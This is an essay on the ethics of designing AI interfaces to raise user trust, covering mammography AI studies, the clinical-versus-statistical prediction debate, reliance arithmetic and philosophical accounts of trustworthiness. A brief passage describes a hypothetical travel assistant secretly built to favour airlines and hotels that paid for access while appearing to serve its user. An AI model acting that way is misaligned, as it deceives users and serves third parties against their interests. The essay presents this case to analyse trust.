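# Whether designers of AI interfaces should ever try to raise user trust

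## What it means to raise a user's trust, and when trust is warranted

Trust in an AI system is a user's willingness to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain. Interface designers can raise or lower that willingness through the wording of an answer, the colour of a warning, a displayed accuracy figure or a friendly voice. People sometimes ignore AI advice that would have helped them, and a design that raises trust may correct that mistake. The same design may also earn money for the vendor (the company that makes or sells the tool) or make work easier for the deployer (the organisation that gives users the tool, such as a hospital or employer). Researchers disagree about what designers should do. Some would raise trust wherever underuse does harm, some would demonstrate the system's reliability and leave trust to the user, and others would raise or lower trust to match the system's reliability.

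In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI system, had already drawn boxes around anything suspicious, and the second reader could confirm a box, dismiss it or add one. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, but no second reader dismissed one that a human had marked. The dismissed tumours were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Radiologists were also less likely to act on AI flags in the ScreenTrustCAD screening trial. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom a single radiologist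 had flagged, yet cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled from the first group and 3.4% of those recalled from the second.

What a designer may do about the 13 cancers depends partly on why the radiologists rejected the AI's marks. Sossavi and colleagues suggest subtle tumours, badly sized boxes and overload from false alarms. Of the 420 lesions the AI marked, 304 were not cancer, and a radiologist who has just dismissed several boxes around harmless calcifications has some reason to doubt the next one. Doubt was useful elsewhere in the same study, where second readers had about twice the odds of ending up right after an AI error as after an equivalent human error. With more trust in the AI, the radiologists might have caught some of the 13 cancers but also accepted more of the false alarms.

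The team, one of whose members works for the AI's vendor, proposes remedies that differ in kind. Training radiologists in the system's typical failures would be a boost, an intervention that builds a person's own competence to judge. Making some boxes stand out more than others would be a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers behaviour without removing options. A confidence score beside each box is a trust cue, meaning any interface feature from which users infer that a system can be trusted, and it is informative if scores are higher on real cancers than on harmless spots. If a designer printed "expert-level AI" next to every box, that label would be an evidence-free cue, one that is equally likely to appear whether or not the system or its answer is good. Any of these methods might lead radiologists to accept more boxes, so the number accepted doesn't show which methods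 a designer may use.

### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the user feels about it. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour, but circumstances can interrupt this sequence. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

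Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Underreliance, or disuse, is rejecting or discounting advice that was right, as when paper-mill operators refused automated controllers that would have helped them. Overreliance, or misuse, is following advice that was wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The goal is selective reliance, which means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better is called algorithm aversion, and it is one of several possible causes of underreliance.

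People's stated trust in AI differs from their behaviour more often than designers tend to assume. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about as much in response to either.

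Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used chatbots heavily despite distrusting them. One who thought AI terrible at mathematics said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that it happens, and a warning label that lowers such a student's trust may not reduce their reliance. Similarly, a designer who reports that a new interface raised scores on a trust questionnaire has not yet shown that anyone acts differently, let alone better.

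Some philosophers would object that nobody can raise trust in a machine, because we can only rely on machines. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lays out the argument. We rely on something, such as a seat belt, when we act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. On Annette Baier's influential account, trust adds the assumption that the other party bears us goodwill. An entity is therefore trustworthy only if it has suitable motives or obligations towards the person trusting it. AI systems have neither, so the argument concludes that they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Defenders of rival accounts answer that trusting a system can mean relying on it without further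 checks once its record justifies doing so, which doesn't require the system to have a mind. Even if Metzinger is right, we can replace "trust" with "reliance" and still ask whether a designer may get a radiologist to rely on the boxes more. People also take a trusting attitude towards software, mistakenly or not. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI, but not that they trust the moon.

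### The two parts of warrant

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system and its makers that make it reasonable to depend on them. A user may fail to see those qualities or see them where they are absent. Warrant is the evidence available to a user that justifies relying on a system for a given task. An excellent mammography tool on its first day in a new clinic may be fully trustworthy even though the radiologists have almost no warrant for following it. Their caution is not a reasoning error, even if it leads to serious harm to a patient.

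In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, similarly distinguish trust in something that is in fact trustworthy from trust that the available evidence justifies. They say the first is what ultimately matters, but users have only the evidence to go on. They argue that this evidence has to cover both competence, meaning whether the system can do what it is supposed to do, and alignment, meaning whether it fits the user's own values and interests. Both apply to the developer as well as the product, because a company needs the skill to build a capable assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that works for its users.

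Their example of a failure of alignment is a travel assistant. The user thinks of it as a friend who books holidays to suit her taste, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Such an assistant could be extremely competent, with bookings that go through and rooms that are clean. A designer could truthfully show the user its flawless record, but that would give her no reason to think the assistant chose the hotel for her sake.

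Alignment matters even for a mammography system, because somebody has to decide how readily the software raises an alarm. Sossavi and colleagues set the threshold so that the AI would match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and it then raised more false alarms than the readers did. A vendor or hospital might choose a different threshold for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits over missed cancers, and a radiologist looking at a box drawn by the software would have no way to tell.

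Users are poor at gathering evidence even of an assistant's competence on their own. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of their answers with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which suggests that the conversations alone gave people almost no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

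Feedback on outcomes corrected misplaced trust in a system's competence, but it would do much less for trust in its alignment. A traveller can find her hotel pleasant even if the assistant chose it to serve someone else's interests. Evidence about whose interests a system serves mostly has to come from outside the interaction, so Manzini and colleagues look for it in the developer's organisational practices and in third-party oversight, as well as in the assistant's design. They add that the more such evidence a user has, the less she needs to trust.

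### When more reliance means fewer errors

If alignment is not in doubt and the only question is accuracy, would it help if users followed the AI's advice more often? When the user and the AI agree, the advice changes nothing, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement doesn't show whether the user relied on the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI when the two disagree.

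Take yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan needs a second look, so that in every disagreement exactly one of the two is right. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *f* the rate at which the user follows right advice, and *g* the rate at which the user follows wrong advice. The user ends up correct either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

accuracy = *fp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)

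In 100 disagreements with *p* = 0.7, the AI is right in 70. A user who follows 40% of all advice, good and bad alike, gets 28 of those 70, and by rejecting 60% of the bad advice gets 18 of the other 30, which makes 46 correct. The same sum for other users gives:

| Share in which the AI is right (*p*) | Follows right advice (*f*) | Follows wrong advice (*g*) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 46% |
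| 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 30% | 74% |

Doubling reliance across the board adds 16 points when *p* is 0.7 and subtracts 8 when it is 0.4. If *f* and *g* both equal *r*, the formula becomes (1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1), which rises with *r* only if *p* exceeds one half. So a uniform rise in reliance helps only when the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. For yes-or-no questions, this means the AI must be more accurate than the user overall on those cases, since their accuracy can differ only where they disagree.

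Selective reliance does well in both halves of the table because the user can tell good advice from bad, not because she follows more of it. The user in the third row follows 65% of the advice and is right 77% of the time. Someone who followed the same share without telling good advice from bad would be right 56% of the time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two times in three and a user follows it two times in three. Final accuracy can then be anywhere between 33% and 100%, depending on which recommendations the user overrides. Guo and colleagues separate the losses caused by relying too much or too little from those caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. An interface that only raises trust can reduce only the first kind.

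Guo and colleagues also think that a common definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, conflates the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes roughly the view they oppose, and treats a user who accepts everything from an accurate system as merely complying, even if results improve. On accuracy alone, Guo and colleagues have the stronger argument. If the AI is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7) and the user cannot tell good advice from bad, following all of it yields 70% accuracy, and no other policy open to that user does better. However, such a user will never catch an error.

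Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide real values for these quantities from ten pooled datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements (*p* ≈ 0.62). People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. By the formula, they got about 52% of the disagreements right, whereas always following the AI would have got them 62%. On average, then, these users would have done better by following the AI more often.

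But the average covers very different tasks. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and the humans 51%. When it was to judge the sentiment of book reviews, the AI was 84% accurate and the humans 88%. If the AI's errors are independent of the humans', *p* is about 0.87 in the first task and 0.42 in the second. Making the same reassuring change to both interfaces would therefore help users in the first task and hurt users in the second.

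A redesign can also change *f* and *g* by different amounts. Its net effect on accuracy is *p* times the rise in *f*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *g*. If *p* is 0.7, a change that makes users follow right advice 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice 30 points more often lowers accuracy by 2 points, even though the AI is the better judge. Something like this could happen if users already accept the obviously good advice and a persuasive cue mainly affects the doubtful cases.

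The analysis so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. If ignoring right advice does harm *m* and following wrong advice does harm *w*, a uniform rise in reliance reduces expected harm when *p* exceeds *w*/(*m* + *w*). This threshold is one half only if the two harms are equal. If following wrong advice is four times as harmful as ignoring right advice, the AI must be right in more than 80% of disagreements for the rise to help.

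The threshold for warranted trust can also be much lower, as German breast screening shows. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a system with a "safety net". If a radiologist reads a scan as unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 breast cancer diagnoses. Only about 9% of the alerts shown led to a confirmed cancer, and although the rejected alerts may have hidden a few more, the alert was usually wrong. If all errors counted equally, radiologists would have done better to ignore it. But heeding every alert is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about ten times as bad as a false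 alarm, which initially means that colleagues discuss the scan at a consensus conference. Most people would readily accept that ratio, but someone still has to choose it, and the woman being screened, the radiologist with a full worklist and the company selling the software may choose differently.

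## The view that harmful underuse justifies raising trust

When a radiologist dismisses a correct AI mark, her patient bears the consequences. On one view, this is enough to justify designing the tool so that she trusts it more. The view grew out of a dispute among psychologists, decades older than modern AI, over whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

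The psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of predicting something about a person from a set of facts. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in a fixed way. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on which studies count as relevant. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce his conclusion that the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the experts', or more accurate, in all but one study. Meehl was cautious about generalising because nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis.

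In one of these studies, the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner up for parole in Illinois, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many were favourable. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a prisoner would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave hard cases undecided, while Burgess used the count to make a prediction for every prisoner.

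In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, found that even a very crude formula could beat the experts. He looked at how well his department had chosen its graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, although that figure rests on 23 students. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached a correlation of 0.38. Standardising the three numbers and adding them with equal weights reached 0.48.

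Dawes explains this by saying that experts are good at identifying relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression model that combined the features they had noted did. He concludes that professionals who prefer their intuition to a better formula are "cheating the people we serve". Making an exception for a candidate with a low score but a special talent can also be unfair to a rejected candidate with a higher score whose talents nobody looked into.

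Grove and colleagues published the largest test of Meehl's conclusion in 2000, after Grove and Meehl had summarised its design and results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The team searched for studies in English since the 1920s that predicted health outcomes or human behaviour using both expert judgement and a formula. They excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people, or in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the expert had more information than the formula. The team took the median difference between the methods within each study and counted the study as favouring one method only if that difference was at least roughly as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula,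 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the expert. Those 8 had no obvious feature in common. Experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula.

Grove and Meehl call it "unethical" to use the less accurate of two methods when so much depends on the result. They are especially critical of clinicians who reject formulas as cold, and argue that choosing a worse method because it feels warmer uses the patient to serve the clinician's own feelings.

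### From formulas to interfaces

Meehl and Dawes were criticising professionals rather than advising designers, but their reasoning extends to an AI tool as follows:

1. The tool is more accurate than the people who use it.
2. Those people reject its advice for bad reasons.
3. Other people suffer from the resulting errors.
4. An available change to the design would reduce that harm.

If all four are true, the designer has a reason to make the change, and perhaps a duty. However, even if a clinician does wrong by ignoring a formula, it does not follow that a designer may try to change her attitude towards it. One argument for allowing this is that a designer who must prevent overreliance must also prevent underreliance, because both lead to wrong decisions that harm someone.

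*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 a German court found Google liable for false answers in its AI search overviews, and rejected the defence that users knew not to trust such answers blindly. Someone who thinks designers are equally responsible for underreliance can cite Grove and Meehl, who note that in decision theory doing nothing is also an action. By that reasoning, a designer who knows that users are ignoring good advice and leaves the interface unchanged has made a choice, and every interface influences users in some way.

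Underreliance and overreliance are less symmetrical when the tool is an optional extra. A doctor who ignores its correct advice does what she would have done without it, whereas a doctor who follows its wrong advice makes an error that the tool caused. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But if a hospital has replaced the second human reader of each mammogram with software, a radiologist who ignores the software leaves the patient with one effective reader instead of two. Underreliance then makes the patient worse off than before the tool arrived, and the designer and the hospital share responsibility for that.

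### When the user knows something the tool does not

Meehl himself described the best-known case in which a person should overrule an accurate formula. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick with the formula. Users of AI tools can be in the same position. If mammography software analyses only the current image and marks a spot that the radiologist knows is a scar from last year's surgery, the software's average accuracy does not settle which of them is right about that spot.

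Grove and Meehl think that experts find exceptions like the broken leg far too often. If experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show that they are not. In most of these studies, the experts even had extra information that could have helped them spot special circumstances. A hip cast is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can verify that it is there and it will almost certainly keep the person from going to the cinema. A parole board's impression that a prisoner has matured is much harder to verify, and nobody knows how strongly it predicts his behaviour.

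This reply shows that overruling the formula is usually a mistake, but it does not show that it always is. As Grove and Meehl point out, many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts and arise because experts weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that out of 100 disagreements on yes-or-no questions, 80 are of this ordinary kind and the formula is right in 56 of them. In the other 20 the expert knows something special, and the expert is right in 15. The results then depend on which disagreements the expert gives up:

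| What the expert does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Overrules the formula every time | 39 |
| Follows the formula every time | 61 |
| Follows it in the 80 ordinary cases, overrules it in the 20 special ones | 71 |
| Overrules it in the 80 ordinary cases, follows it in the 20 special ones | 29 |

A design that raises trust in all of the tool's answers can bring the expert from 39 to 61. To get to 71, she needs a way to tell which of her objections are good. Grove and Meehl acknowledge the danger shown in the last row, which is that talking experts out of their considered objections could lower accuracy if their ordinary errors stayed the same. This is less likely when the tool's answer is on the screen, since the expert then notices the ordinary disagreements too. They recommend teaching experts that the formula usually does better and that experts should overrule it only for very clear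 reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined these deliberate exceptions separately.

Grove and Meehl are inclined to count the 64 tied studies in the formula's favor because a formula is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to buy a formula, but it gives little support to the argument that underuse is harmful. On yes-or-no questions, a uniform rise in reliance prevents no errors if the tool is only as accurate as its user.

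### Good reasons for refusing accurate advice

Grove and Meehl attribute most resistance to formulas to causes that have nothing to do with accuracy. Professionals fear for their jobs and self-image, are attached to their theories, or dislike the idea of a machine outdoing a person. They think the main cause is that training programmes fail to teach the evidence. Dawes adds that experience can mislead. An admissions officer sees a favoured candidate do well and takes this as proof of his own good judgement, though the programme itself may account for much of the success. Dawes also recalls a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had done better.

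More recent research also describes refusals that look irrational. According to the literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often reject an algorithm that they know to be more accurate, even when this leaves them worse off, and experts tend to do so more than other people. The review also describes the opposite tendency, to follow advice more readily because it comes from an algorithm. A designer therefore cannot assume that a given group of users is biased against the tool.

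Even a user who knows that the tool is more accurate may worry about being blamed for following it. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports an experiment in which using AI advice evoked stronger regret than relying on human advice, and going against the prevailing norm made regret worse. A doctor who follows a senior colleague into an error can share the blame, while one who follows software may have to face a lawsuit alone. Her caution is reasonable for her, but it could lead her to miss a patient's cancer. If a designer persuades her to trust the tool and the liability rules stay the same, the patient gains and the doctor carries the added legal risk. If the hospital agreed to cover doctors who follow the tool in good faith, it would remove her reason for refusing without having to change her opinion of the tool's accuracy.

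Professionals may also have to explain their decisions. Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her based on numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. His answer is that they can't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. This is a good reply if she wants a more accurate decision. If she wants to know why they turned her down, she can check and dispute a sum of three numbers, but not a score that a complex AI model produces without explanation. A committee that declines to rely on such a model for this reason isn't making a statistical mistake.

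Users may also doubt that a tool tested elsewhere will work on their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula beat clinicians by 20% in several places, it would probably still beat them in a new clinic after losing half that advantage, and that nobody has validated the local clinicians either. They are confident partly because simple formulas work well even with the wrong weights. But that finding is about formulas that add up a handful of variables, so it doesn't show that an image-recognition system will work in a hospital with different scanners. They also warn that an interpretation isn't a statistical prediction just because a computer printed it. A chatbot that gives medical advice therefore needs its own record, because the 136 studies aren't evidence of its accuracy. Grove and Meehl propose an easy check, which is to tally hits and misses for a few hundred cases during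 ordinary work.

Finally, a user may weigh errors differently. Remus and Jenicke objected to Dawes that correlations don't account for some mistakes doing more harm than others. Dawes replied that they had not identified any harms that would make clinical judgement the better choice. In breast screening the harms are easier to identify, and a radiologist who rejects many marks may take false alarms more seriously than the hospital does.

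### Who suffers, and what would help

The argument from harm has force because parolees, applicants and patients do not choose the method by which others judge them, so a professional cannot defend a bad method by saying that the mistake is hers to make. That defence is available to a traveller who ignores an AI's advice about her own holiday. Raising her trust for her own good would need a different justification, which would have to explain why the designer's view of her interests should prevail over hers.

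It is also uncertain whether the available designs would reduce the harm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several remedies from earlier research, including letting users adjust an algorithm's predictions to give them a sense of control. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. But the adjustments can bring back some of the errors that the algorithm would have avoided. In a study by Melton that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the college grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. With the formula's help, the weaker counsellors improved enough to match the better ones. Showing people a formula's prediction may therefore help weaker judges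 but still lead to less accurate predictions than using the formula alone.

Some defenders of formulas would therefore take the human out of the decision. Dawes (2002) argues in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules in Psychological Practice* that when a well-validated rule outperforms professional judgement, professionals should leave the prediction entirely to the rule. The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that experts should sometimes hand over their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve". If the argument from harm works, it supports removing the human at least as well as it supports persuading them. A hospital that keeps a radiologist presumably does so because she sometimes knows better than the software. If it uses a design that gets her to accept every mark the software makes, it loses that benefit while leaving her responsible for the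 result.

The argument gives a designer good reason to try to raise use, provided that the tool has proved effective on similar cases and that the errors harm someone other than the user. It does not establish which methods are acceptable. Publishing the software's local results might prevent some harm, and so might printing "expert-level AI" beside every mark. However, if a software update made the system worse, the local results would eventually reveal it, while the label would still encourage radiologists to accept its marks. Dawes and Meehl tried to persuade their colleagues with evidence, and Dawes suggested that sceptical clinicians keep careful records of their own predictions so they could see for themselves how often they were wrong.

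## The view that designers should prove reliability and leave trust to users

Some writers think that designers should persuade people only by giving them evidence, as Dawes did with his sceptical colleagues. On their view, a designer should build a system that deserves trust, show users the evidence and let them decide how much to trust it. If users still reject good advice, the designer may improve the system or the evidence, but should not try to change users' attitudes by other means.

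The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known case for this view, although she was writing about doctors, auditors and politicians rather than software. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the common claims that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* objects to the aim of having more trust because trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, which was valuable only to him, and they would have lost more if they had trusted him more. O'Neill adds that mistrust can be misplaced too, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine and so left their children at risk of measles. She concludes that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, and that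 success can't be judged by the total amount of trust.

In the same talk, O'Neill names three marks of a trustworthy person: competence in the relevant matters, honesty and reliability. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she wouldn't trust them to post a letter because they are forgetful. Mammography software would be competent if it could find small tumours, and reliable if it found them week after week with the hospital's own scanners. Honesty is harder to apply because software has no intentions, but a developer can make honest or dishonest claims about it, and a displayed confidence of 95% is misleading if such answers are right only 70% of the time. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill adds motivation to the list. The travel assistant that favours hotels which have paid for access might be competent and reliable, but its maker would fail on motivation.

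O'Neill also says that nobody can obtain trust by direct methods, because the other party gives or withholds it. This seems wrong as a claim about psychology, since con artists obtain trust directly, and O'Neill (2002) herself says in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that they often get away with it. It is more plausible as a claim about well-placed trust. A reassuring label can make users more trusting, but it doesn't make their trust better placed. The designer controls how good the system is and what evidence users see, but users have to judge that evidence.

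Users usually have to judge whether to trust something specific. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone in the 90% may still distrust a doctor who treated her badly, and would be right to. A radiologist may rate her trust in AI at seven out of ten, but that rating doesn't establish whether she should accept the box an AI has drawn on the scan in front of her. Other people's trust is no substitute for evidence either. O'Neill mocks advertisements that claim 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and a banner reading "trusted by 500 hospitals" has the same fault.

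### Trust as a design target

Matthew Bolton, a human factors engineer, argues in the journal *Ergonomics in Design* that trust is too imprecise to be an engineering target and that designers can manipulate it against users. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024), in the same journal, also questions proposals to "design in" trust and suggests treating trusting as something that emerges.

Trust questionnaires support the charge of imprecision. Everett and colleagues list twelve scales for measuring trust in AI and similar systems, with 3 to 40 questions each. Some cover only performance, while others also cover whether the system has integrity or acts in the user's interest. One includes the statement "I like using the system for decision making", and a designer could raise that score by making the software more pleasant. Another has an item on whether users believe the system rather than themselves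 when they are unsure about a result. Whether a high score on that item is desirable depends on how good the system is. By contrast, two teams that measure a false-alarm rate on the same scans can agree on whether it has gone down.

A hospital can still use these scales to find out whether its staff ignore a tool because they find it unreliable, find it hard to understand or distrust the motives behind it. But if the hospital tells its designers to raise the overall score, they can do so without fixing any of the problems the staff reported.

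Everett and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems "to be trustworthy, not trusted". They cite studies in which people trusted AI too much when making financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians. They also warn that research on what raises trust can easily become a guide to making systems more trusted, whether or not the systems deserve it. They argue that even well-founded trust may not be a reason to use a system. If an AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, schools would still have to decide whether they wanted to replace teachers with it. But they also say that people should trust a system to the degree that it is trustworthy, which gives designers some reason to care about users' attitudes. Everett and colleagues therefore only partly support leaving trust to users.

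The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti also writes about the contrast between trustworthy and trusted systems. In earlier work, he and his colleagues defended the idea of trustworthy AI against Metzinger's charge that it is nonsense. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. In both, someone who is vulnerable depends on something reliable, but reliability alone is not enough. Trust in people also requires goodwill or a sense of obligation, while trust in AI also requires fairness, transparency, respect for human autonomy and human oversight. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) add that we could also answer Metzinger's objection by giving up the assumption that "trust" applies to AI literally.

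Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the word "trustworthy" because an accuracy figure leaves out much of what it covers. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list seven requirements, and technical robustness and safety is one of them. The paper's main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems have matched or beaten doctors in testing, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall result to a clinic where most patients have dark skin. So a designer who wants to demonstrate trustworthiness has to show whom the system works for and who is responsible when it is wrong.

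In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), Zanotti gives three reasons why designers should not make trust itself their goal. One is that trust depends on many things unrelated to whether a system deserves it. Everett and colleagues describe a review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people answer surveys. But if much of it is real, an interface that leads the average Spanish user to trust a system about the right amount could lead the average Malaysian user to trust it far too much.

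Zanotti also objects that some common ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable. Making software seem human is a likely example. He and his colleagues had already pointed to chatbots that companies market as virtual friends, and to the habit of saying that software "understands" or "reasons", which may lead people to credit it with abilities it lacks. The European guidelines say an AI system should not present itself as human. Zanotti and colleagues think following this rule helps build well-founded trust, though a designer who only wanted more trust might do the opposite.

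His remaining worry is that people who trust a system may stop checking it, which on some accounts is what trusting it means. If a later software update introduces a fault, a trusting doctor is less likely to notice. But a tool that she has to check every time saves her little work. A hospital can have someone else check it, for example by auditing a sample of cases each month, so that she can rely on the tool without it going unchecked.

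### What counts as a demonstration

A display is evidence of reliability only if a less reliable system would probably have made it look worse. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) makes a similar point about explainable AI, the field concerned with showing why a system gave an answer. Raising trust is one of the field's main goals, yet an explanation that reveals an error should lower trust. If a company tests ten explanation designs and keeps the ones that raise trust the most, it may discard those that best expose mistakes.

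The most direct way to pass this test is with a local accuracy record, which shows how often the tool has been right on the hospital's own patients, with its own equipment. Accuracy during development is weaker evidence because real use may involve kinds of cases that were rare in the training and test data, as Zanotti and colleagues point out. The most useful part of the record covers disagreements between the tool and the user, but these are the hardest cases to score. If a radiologist dismisses a mark and nobody follows the patient up, the hospital can't tell whether the tool was right. A record of only the marks she accepted would include the tool's false alarms but omit many of her mistakes.

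Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure reliability precisely. Suppose a clinic has scored 30 disagreements and the tool was right in 21 of them, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%, so the tool may be hardly better than a coin toss in these cases. With 210 right out of 300, the interval narrows to between 65% and 75%. An honest display would show the number of cases next to the percentage, even though this is less impressive than the percentage alone.

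Error rates by case type tell users when to follow the tool. Suppose that a skin-cancer tool and a dermatologist give different yes-or-no answers about 100 lesions:

| Patients | Disagreements | Tool right | Dermatologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Darker skin | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 |

If the dermatologist knows only the bottom row, her best policy is to follow the tool every time, and she is right in 70 cases. If she can see the rows above, she can follow it for patients with lighter skin and overrule it for the others, and be right in 78. All of the improvement is among patients with darker skin, for whom correct decisions rise from 6 to 14. But breaking down the figures also makes them less certain. If the 30 disagreements in the small clinic fall equally into three types and the tool is right in 7 out of 10 of one type, the interval for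 that type runs from 40% to 89%, which is too wide for the doctor to know whether to follow the tool. Clinics could pool their data to get larger samples, but the figures would then be less specific to each clinic.

A trial period with feedback lets users see the evidence for themselves. The doctor records her own answer before she sees the tool's, and later learns which was right. This is close to the tally Grove and Meehl proposed, and the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that the feedback makes a large difference. In cancer screening, the correct answer may not be known for years. A hospital could give feedback sooner by running the trial on old scans whose outcomes it already knows, provided the vendor didn't choose the scans.

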